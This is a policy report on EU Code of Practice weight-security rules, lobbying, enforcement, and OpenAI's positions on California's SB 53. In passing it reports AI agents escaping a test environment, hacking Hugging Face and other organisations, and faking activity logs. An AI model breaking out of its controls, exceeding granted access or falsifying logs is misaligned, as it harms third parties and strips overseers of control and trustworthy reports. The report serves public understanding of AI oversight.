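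The providers argued that existing laws already protected intellectual property, including model weights, and that legislators should update those laws if they were inadequate. But intellectual property law mainly lets an owner sue a thief, which is of little use against a foreign intelligence service. It also chiefly protects the owner's interests, and much of the purpose of the Code's security commitment is to protect everyone else from what a thief might do with the model.

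They also warned that disclosing where weights are stored could help attackers. The warning is reasonable, but the December draft required companies to keep a registry of locations but not to publish it, and a separate measure limited what they had to reveal about their security. In March the drafters changed "a registry" to "a secure internal registry", which should have addressed the concern.

The other paper, the unsigned *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, asked for "more risk-based and outcome-oriented" security measures that distinguished between more and less sensitive assets and deferred to technical standards where feasible. It did not ask for any security measure to be deleted. Several of the standards it recommended were already in the December draft.

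The table compares the main requests in the two papers with the next two texts.

| Request | March 2025 | July 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the measures on storing and accessing weights | Kept, with examples instead of a required list | Kept, with a required list | None |
| Set outcomes instead of prescribing measures | Adopted, with SL3 as the outcome | Companies may substitute equivalent measures | Close in March, partial in July |
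| Do not require dedicated storage devices | Only an example | Removed | Full |
| Avoid the unclear term "algorithmic insights" | Kept, as an example of information critical to training | Removed | Full by July |
| Avoid the unclear term "non-controlled devices" | Changed to "unmanaged devices" | Unchanged from March | Partial |
| Avoid open-ended duties to use confidential computing | "If feasible" | "As appropriate" | Partial |
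| Treat assets according to their risk | Companies may prioritise riskier models | Companies may increase protection as capabilities grow | Close |

The evidence that industry influenced the March draft is fairly strong. The providers had complained about prescriptive measures and asked for "outcome-based security goals". The drafters then wrote that they had adopted an "outcome-based approach" in response to feedback about prescriptiveness. Companies that wanted more flexibility clearly got some, though this does not show that the joint paper was decisive, since others probably made the same complaint.

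The July changes are harder to explain. The drafters removed dedicated devices and algorithmic insights from the text, both of which the joint paper had criticised by name. But there was another round of comments between the paper and these changes, and somebody may have made a better case for them there.

Neither paper asks the drafters to remove SL3 from the security commitment, so no known submission requested the most important change in the final text. The providers criticised the draft for not focusing on outcome-based goals, although SL3 was arguably such a goal. They may have objected to the level in private, or only after March, when the drafters made SL3 an explicit minimum and added the SL4 requirement.

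### Security as an argument against other rules

Companies and trade groups also cited security in opposing other parts of the Code. In the joint position paper, the providers objected to giving outside evaluators "grey-box and white-box access", meaning partial or full access to a model's inner workings. They called such access a "red line" and said it could create serious vulnerabilities and conflict with the security commitment. They wanted outsiders to work only through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

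This is partly true, because every additional person with access to a model's internals is a potential insider threat, and evaluators may have weaker security than the developer. But a developer could give evaluators access to some of a model's internal calculations without giving them a copy of its weights, and could have them work on its premises under supervision. Some risks are also hard to assess from a model's answers alone, particularly if the model might behave differently during a test.

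The drafters did not accept the API limit the companies wanted. Under the final text, evaluators should have adequate access, which may include a model's internal calculations and a version with fewer safeguards. Companies must consider the security risks of this access and take appropriate precautions, and outside evaluators must have suitable information security. These requirements address most of the companies' security concern.

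CCIA Europe (2024), the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the second draft would introduce measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models", and also complained about trade secrets and confidential information. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, objected to the third draft too, telling Euronews (2025) that the transparency obligations threatened trade secrets and that the external risk assessments were burdensome. He still saw a "disproportionate burden on AI providers" in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued the day the final Code appeared. These complaints are too general to match to a particular security measure.

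The German internet trade group eco made a more specific argument about the Code's transparency rules, warning that a detailed breakdown of information about a model, such as its energy use, might help malicious actors find vulnerabilities. This seems much less plausible than the objection to outside access. Energy figures might reveal something about a model's size or a data centre's capacity, which would interest competitors, but they would rarely help anyone break in.

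### Requests for more security measures

Some respondents wanted the drafters to add security requirements. The European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, wanted companies to have a plan for responding to security breaches. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) also called for European standards bodies to develop cybersecurity standards to support the AI Act and the Code.

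The December draft already required a security team to handle and recover from breaches. The final text keeps this requirement but does not expressly require a plan, so the committee gained little. It believed it had done better in the previous round, when, by its count, the drafters adopted eight of its twelve recommendations.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that let organisations pay outsiders to report flaws in their software, also submitted comments. The company says in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it recommended red-teaming, ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and bug bounties, and that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. All three practices are in Appendix 4. Red-teaming was already in the first draft, and the other two were added in December. HackerOne may have contributed to those additions,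 depending on when it commented.

HackerOne's case also shows that not all companies want fewer security rules. A bug bounty requirement imposes costs on developers but brings customers to firms that sell bug bounty programmes. The final text is something of a compromise, because it limits the bounties to the public-facing parts of a company's systems and requires them only "as appropriate".

### Whether the drafts went beyond industry practice

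Few of the 26 measures in the December draft were the "untested controls" that the providers complained about. Their complaint implies that the draft demanded more than responsible companies were already doing, which is unconvincing for most of the measures. Software updates, encryption, background checks and restrictions on who can enter a data centre are ordinary precautions in many industries. The drafters tied them to established standards, including several that the unsigned paper recommended as a more flexible alternative. A company could still reasonably dislike having to adopt every measure.

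The complaint is more persuasive for confidential computing. The drafters wrote "once available and practical", which acknowledged that the technology might not yet be ready for large AI models. The complaint is most persuasive for the SL4 requirement in the March draft, because the drafters gave an example in which SL4 defences did not yet exist.

SL3 is the difficult case. The evaluation group METR wrote an example safety framework that set SL3 as the minimum, with higher requirements for more dangerous models. The example shows that a company could easily have put the March requirement into its own policy, but not that any company's defences would have met it.

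Anthropic's practice is somewhat better evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, compared company practices with the final Code and noted that Anthropic had deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, a level in the company's own safety policy. The ASL-3 security standard is broadly aimed at non-state attackers and insiders, much like SL3. At least one leading developer was therefore prepared to adopt a similar goal voluntarily within months of the March draft.

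A company's stated goal does not prove that its defences work, and other developers may have been further behind. But a minimum standard is supposed to require something of the companies that are behind. An SL3 minimum would have changed little if every signatory had already reached that level. The final text allows any signatory that had not to remain below SL3, provided that it adopts the listed measures and can persuade the AI Office that the risk of theft is acceptable.

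## Company access to the Code's drafters and the decision to sign

The published comments explain only some of the changes to the Code's security commitment, and none contains a request to remove SL3. But companies could also speak privately to the drafters and the Commission, and could threaten not to sign.

Most of the public evidence about these private contacts comes from an investigation that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published in April 2025. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed lobby papers from Meta, Google, Microsoft and others. Corporate Europe Observatory exists to challenge corporate influence on EU policy, so its conclusions call for some caution, but its account of the meetings is fairly specific.

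### Workshops, surveys and private meetings

The thirteen experts who drafted the Code took comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Participants could attend plenary sessions and working group meetings and answer written surveys about the drafts.

Most participants could say very little at the meetings, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. They had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool, and vote for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular.

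Developers of general-purpose models could also attend separate workshops with the working group chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was among the European companies on the list. Sources told the two campaign groups that the other participants never received the promised minutes of these workshops.

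Civil society organisations got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The drafters later made more than minor changes to the security commitment, removing SL3 and bringing back a required list of defences.

Companies could also go directly to the Commission. In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber developers in the plenary, where participants voted on questions, but developers also had workshops that no one else could attend. Google and Microsoft also sent papers to EU member states, whose representatives sit on the AI Board and had to approve the Code.

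There is a reasonable case for separate workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. A company also can't safely describe the weak points in its defences to a meeting of 1,000 people. But the organisers could have circulated minutes without those details. Without any minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether any company used the workshops to argue against SL3.

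### What the confidential papers asked for

In a confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. That draft was the first to include SL3 and the 26 required security measures, so Meta may have had them in mind. However, the passages Corporate Europe Observatory quotes do not mention security.

The investigation's best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that companies must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft made this change. The campaign groups concluded that the two companies had coordinated their positions, which seems likely, although both may have copied the wording from a trade association. The match between the requests and the draft does not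 prove that the requests caused the change, but it is closer than any match between a named company's request and the Code's security wording.

The groups also found that the third draft softened several copyright measures that Google and Microsoft disliked. For example, a duty to do "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them.

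None of the investigation's evidence is about the security commitment. An employee of a non-profit told the groups that the industry had resisted rules on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but added that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Protecting weights is a form of risk mitigation, so the remark is weak evidence that security was not the companies' main concern. The investigation appeared more than two months before the final Code, so it could not have covered the removal of SL3.

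The unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another industry paper on the second draft from the German lobby register, comes a little closer to addressing the security commitment. It criticises the draft's numerical targets, all of which the drafters dropped in March, for distracting companies from "real model safety". One of those targets concerned the protection of unreleased weights, but the paper does not single it out or object to protecting weights. It mentions security only to argue against disclosure, warning that details of a model's size, training infrastructure and energy use would create vulnerabilities.

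### The replies and the complaint about consultants

The Commission did not answer the campaign groups before they published. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier later told Euronews that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported. The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops reserved for model developers, unless Regnier meant only the channels open to everyone. The drafting chairs, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not seem to have replied publicly.

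The investigation also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. These were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Sources said their work included reviewing or summarising the written comments. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consultants had done, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

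In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because the firms had a commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

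The consultants' ties gave the Commission good reason to explain how it had checked for conflicts. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors. A consultant summarising hundreds of submissions could easily give some more prominence than others. But no one has shown that this happened, and a firm that sells advice on complying with the AI Act does not obviously benefit from weaker rules.

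The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In 2026 Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho described three open inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One concerns possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, including on energy reporting, but none concerns the consultants.

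### Refusing to sign as a bargaining tool

A voluntary code is of little use to the Commission if the main developers do not sign it. Early in 2025, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

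The US government also put pressure on the Commission, which confirmed in April 2025 that it had received a letter from the US Mission to the EU objecting to the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Bloomberg reported that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome in the letter and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. These objections were to the Code as a whole, and nothing in the reports suggests that the US government wanted weaker protection for American companies' models.

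By June, some American companies may have seen more of the text than anyone else outside the drafting team. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a small number of leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Oueslati worked on EU AI policy at a think tank, The Future Society. They did not name the companies or describe their requests.

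Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave some support to the claim about meetings. In July he told Reuters that Microsoft welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" (republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), but he may have been referring to the developer workshops.

The drafters removed SL3 between March and July 2025, a span that includes the period Nemitz and Oueslati described. Private lobbying is therefore a plausible explanation, but it is no better supported than the alternatives, such as legal doubts about SL3.

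Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had more bargaining power than it realised. Companies that want to sell in the EU must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign, and the Commission could give the Code general validity without their signatures. They also thought American courts might treat a refusal to follow the Code as evidence of negligence. On security, the first two points are strong because Article 55 also binds developers that refuse to sign.

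### Who signed and what they said

The day after the Code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI all said they were still studying it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI soon announced that it would sign. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe. OpenAI later cited its signature when lobbying in California. Smith said Microsoft was likely to sign and wanted to "find a way to be supportive".

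Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He did not give security as an example. The duty to protect models would have been a poor example because it is in the Act itself, although he could have argued that some of the 25 listed measures went beyond the Act. Meta also had less reason than most developers to object to those measures, because it published the weights of its main models at the time and the security commitment exempts published weights.

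Elon Musk's xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July. xAI said it signed because it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Its choice to sign only this chapter, which contains the security commitment, is the clearest sign that a developer could tolerate that commitment.

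None of these four companies publicly named a security duty as a reason to sign or refuse.

The Commission confirmed on 1 August 2025 that companies could use the Code to show compliance with the Act. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first signatories.

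The list was slightly shorter by September 2026, when the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only one chapter. Meta was still missing, as were DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese developers. At least one small company, Accexible, was on the list in April but not in September. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission gave no reason for the change.

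### What a signature shows about security

A signature is better evidence than silence, because it is a commitment the company could have avoided. Signatures are also more informative than the campaign for a veto of SB 1047, because a company that objected mainly to the safety and security rules could have signed only the Code's other two chapters. No company on the Commission's list did this. That means little for many of the smaller signatories, which have no models with systemic risk and so are not subject to the security commitment.

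Companies also had good reasons to sign a chapter they disliked. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way and may face more requests for information and access to their models. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act for two years, but it signed after the Commission declined.

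The Commission also told signatories that they did not have to implement everything at once, giving as its only example the "time required to implement the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6". It promised to treat companies that were not ready as acting in good faith. This suggests that the Commission expected some signatories to fall short of the security commitment when they signed. Signing therefore shows that a company was willing to work towards the 25 measures or equivalents, but not that it already had them or thought them necessary.

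The Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to justify its security measures by comparison with the Code's for any model with systemic risk whose weights it keeps private.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Until then, it could do little to a developer that neglected its security. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum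 fine is therefore at least €15 million, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know above all how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers received no request, she said, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

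OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Both had also signed the Code, which evidently did not exempt them from a formal request.

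The incidents did not involve stolen weights, but they are relevant to the security commitment, which treats AI models as possible insider threats. Virkkunen listed three topics for the requests, starting with security, which includes whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers say this exemption includes testing. If they are right, the Act might not require a developer to secure a powerful model during testing, even though a thief could already copy the weights. Signatories have promised in the Code to protect unreleased weights, but it is doubtful that the Commission could fine a company for breaking that promise where the Act did not apply.

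The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. Few people have the expertise to judge whether a company's defences would stop the attackers named in its Security Goal, and developers can pay them much more than the AI Office can.

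Companies have a new way to influence the rules. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Several of the security measures apply only "as appropriate", so the taskforce's discussions could affect how much protection the Code requires even if the text stays the same. The AI Office must also review the text at least every two years, giving companies another chance to ask for changes.

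## OpenAI's requests on SB 53 in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California asking for lighter requirements, citing its decision to sign the EU Code of Practice. The change would have let leading developers avoid telling the public how they protect their model weights. A year later, OpenAI asked the state for stricter requirements concerning models that break out of their developers' own systems.

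### Compliance by signature

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom about duplicate rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider developers "compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. He gave the example of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with which OpenAI had agreed to test its models' national security capabilities.

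Lehane put no limit on which state requirements a signature or agreement would satisfy. His request would therefore have covered SB 53's published account of weight security as well as its incident reports, though he did not name SB 53 or mention model weights.

| | The Code | CAISI agreement | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | 25 measures or equivalents, sufficient to stop the attackers the company names | No known requirement | No minimum, but a large developer must follow its own published practices |
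| Who sees the description | Mainly the EU's AI Office | No known requirement | The public, apart from redactions |
| Reporting stolen weights | Within five days, for a serious breach | No known requirement | Within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury |
| Who can impose a penalty | The European Commission, under the AI Act, since August 2026 | No known penalty | California's Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |

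A developer that signed and followed the Code would have had to protect its weights better than SB 53 requires. But Californians would have lost the public description of the developer's defences, and their Attorney General could not have acted if the developer broke its promises.

Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the Code, so a developer could have signed it, neglected its defences and still counted as compliant. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for these models. During that period, neither California nor the Commission could have fined such a developer for poor security. The letter also did not say which chapters of the Code a developer had to sign, so a company might have argued that the copyright chapter was enough.

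The federal option would have done even less for security. CAISI's tests might show that a model could help someone build a weapon, and so would be dangerous if stolen, but the arrangement as OpenAI described it did not require developers to protect the model from theft. A company that chose this option would no longer have had to follow SB 53's weak rule on weight security, and no other rule would have replaced it.

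OpenAI would not have had to do anything new to qualify, because it had already announced that it would sign the Code and committed to working with CAISI.

### The case against duplicate rules

OpenAI mainly argued that overlapping state laws would slow innovation without making anyone safer. In a public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year could create a "patchwork" of rules. Lehane added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their US competitors had to follow inconsistent ones. He also argued that federal and international bodies could run tests that a state could not, particularly those requiring sensitive information.

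These arguments are fairly weak when applied to weight security. SB 53 lets each developer choose its defences, so it is hard to see how the law could conflict with the Code's list. A company could describe to Californians the measures it had already adopted for the EU. Its extra burden would be some drafting and the risk of a penalty for not following what it published. The point about testing was also largely irrelevant, because SB 53 did not ask California to test models.

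OpenAI had a better case on incident reports. A company dealing with a break-in might have to send different reports to several governments, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. A single report that all of them accepted would save time when the company's security staff had little to spare.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, makes the most useful criticism of the letter. It distinguishes harmonisation, in which governments align their definitions and cut paperwork but keep their own enforcement powers, from substitution, in which complying with one set of rules automatically counts as complying with another. OpenAI spoke of harmonisation but asked for substitution. The piece also points out that CAISI's evaluations may involve classified information and that California could not enforce the agreements behind them.

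Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the request as a free pass for companies that followed looser guidelines. That description fits the federal option but not the Code, whose security provisions are much stricter than SB 53's.

The same article quoted Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. He called the company's professed interest in federal leadership "very disingenuous", because it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Lehane's letter can't establish a motive, but it asked California to accept a company's signature on the Code. A company mainly worried about duplication could instead have asked the state to accept proof that it was following the Code.

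Lehane also wanted California to exempt smaller developers. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold less than four weeks after his letter. His is the closest public request to that change, but he suggested no figure, and the bill already exempted the smallest companies.

### What California will accept instead

SB 53 contains a much narrower version of OpenAI's idea. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose standards are similar to the state's or stricter. A developer that complies with a designated document satisfies the corresponding state rule.

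The clause is in the law's section on incident reports and replaces only the duty to report incidents. A large developer that uses the clause must still publish how it protects unreleased weights. SB 53 already excludes most thefts of weights from its reporting duty, so the clause makes little difference to weight security.

OpenAI therefore got California to accept in principle that federal rules could replace some of the state's own. It did not get California to recognize the Code, which is not federal, or an agreement between one company and CAISI, which is not a law, regulation or guidance document. Developers must also comply with the federal standard, whereas Lehane had asked for credit on signing. The state decides whether to designate a federal standard.

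The clause may matter more in future, because a federal agency could supply a suitable standard in a guidance document without Congress passing a law. But the document would have to cover incident reporting. The planned federal framework that Faegre Drinker (2026) described in June 2026 would let developers voluntarily give the government early access to their models, but it would not specify when to report a theft.

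It is unclear whether OpenAI's letter led to the clause. Anthropic and many trade groups had also said they preferred federal rules, so legislators had other reasons to accommodate such rules.

### Why a model's hacking triggered no report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

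This is understandable, because a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below that scale.

The closest fit in SB 53 was its provision on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to bring it out. That exception may not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, not their honesty. The state's conclusion was probably right, but a lawyer could have disputed it.

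An amendment from the previous September may have made the difference. Until then, a loss of control also counted if it damaged property, which might have included another company's systems.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, but that bill also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that this one was covered. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53's narrower scope, saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

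Although there was no duty to report the incident, Attorney General Rob Bonta could still seek a penalty if OpenAI had broken its own framework, and he announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The amendments OpenAI wanted

OpenAI made its second request in a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026), the company wanted SB 53 to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". It limited these incidents to behaviour that might "bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information".

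OpenAI also asked for "strengthening cybersecurity protections throughout the model-development lifecycle". The stated purpose was "to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

This second part would have brought back something like SB 1047's duty to protect, but in a narrower form aimed at models that get past their developers' controls. Some defences against such models would also help against theft. If a company isolates its training systems so that a model cannot reach the internet, an intruder will find it harder to send the weights out. Other defences, such as monitoring what a model does during a test, would not help much against a spy with an employee's password.

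OpenAI also did not ask legislators to remove the injury condition from the rule on stolen weights, so developers still would not have had to report most thefts to the state.

The post left other questions open, including how strong the new protections had to be and which developers would have to adopt them. OpenAI later clarified one point. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September that the company had advocated a duty in California to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model broke into another organisation's systems. This notice would help the victim limit the damage, but other companies with the same weakness might hear nothing unless the state also received a report.

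His wording was also broader than the August post's, because it covered a model that materially altered or destroyed another organisation's protected systems even if it compromised no confidential information. By then, Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident that might have fallen outside the August definition.

### Welcome and suspicion

Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and was now general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, welcomed the specific request. He thought the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helped. But he found the company's statement that it supported SB 53 "a little funny", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI backed the bill only after Newsom signed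 it.

Others doubted OpenAI's motives. The company had recently paused some of its training, and Pranav Dixit of Business Insider noted that it could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, thought the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that "smaller upstarts" could not easily afford the monitoring and extra staff, which would create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had argued much the same in 2025, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

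OpenAI's experience partly supports Kimura. The company said its new safeguards had needed substantial engineering work and had delayed its research at great cost. Because it had already paid for them, it had a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same.

OpenAI did not say whether the new duties would have a revenue threshold, which affects how much they would hurt small companies. The threshold in SB 53's framework rules would exempt most start-ups, but duties modelled on its reporting rule, which has no revenue threshold, would cover more companies. Kimura himself accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they also gave OpenAI an advantage.

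### The end of the session

OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. The legislature does not appear to have adopted the request. In his September essay, Lehane endorsed four California bills that had passed, none of which amended SB 53. He also referred to OpenAI's proposal for a notice duty in the past tense.

Two of the four bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside assessments of AI. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets rules on the registration and independence of AI auditors. Both became law, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). They may eventually make it easier for California to require audits of weight security, a requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 a year earlier. OpenAI described the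 two laws as setting standards for assessors and auditors, and did not describe either as requiring developers to hire one or to monitor a model in training.

OpenAI can take little credit for the bills' wording, since it announced its support only after the legislature had passed them. It said it had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Several technology trade associations had opposed SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*.

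At an oversight hearing on SB 53 in late October, Bauer-Kahan said her colleagues would introduce a "comprehensive" package of AI bills when the next session began. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that legislators also invited AI companies to help write the new rules.

### What other developers said

No other developer seems to have taken a public position on OpenAI's August amendments. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts by their own models, so both had some reason to comment. They may not have done so because little time was left in the session.

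Anthropic soon made a different request. In September Newsom had ordered a working group to recommend, within two months, how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's 15 October letter to Newsom. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophe. Under the proposal, the court could stop the developer from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further.

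This only partly reverses Anthropic's 2024 opposition to enforcement before harm occurs, because its proposal that year made an exception for imminent catastrophe. But Amodei was wary of injunctions then, whereas Anthropic now wanted outside evaluators to supply the evidence for a court order.

Anthropic also wanted safety auditors to work inside leading AI companies, paid from a state-run fund that developers would contribute to. These auditors could check whether a company followed its published rules on access to weights, and they would depend less on the company than auditors it paid directly. In its recommendations five days later, OpenAI also backed in-house auditors, but it did not back court orders to block risky models. Press accounts of the two submissions do not mention any new duty to protect weights from theft or to report thefts.

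### Whether New York and Illinois are stricter

OpenAI says it has supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as well as California's law. The Next Web says the New York and Illinois laws have stronger requirements than California's. That seems true of some reporting and verification duties, but there is no clear evidence that either state requires developers to protect their model weights to a higher standard.

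In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 required developers to report hacking only if it caused physical harm, whereas the bill then awaiting the New York governor's signature covered incidents with the potential for serious harm. The New York bill would therefore have required developers to report, within 72 hours, many thefts that SB 53 does not cover. It is unclear how much of this requirement remained in the law that OpenAI later endorsed.

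Illinois also required independent verification of developers' key disclosures, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026). If those disclosures include security practices, a verifier could catch a company that promised daily checks on access to its model weights and then skipped them, but could do much less about one that had promised only a password and a yearly staff review.

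In the same essay, published shortly before the Hugging Face disclosure, Lehane urged states to keep to a few common elements and warned against "policy creep". He listed safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essentials. Five weeks later OpenAI asked California to add monitoring during training and stronger cybersecurity. By September he was writing that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".
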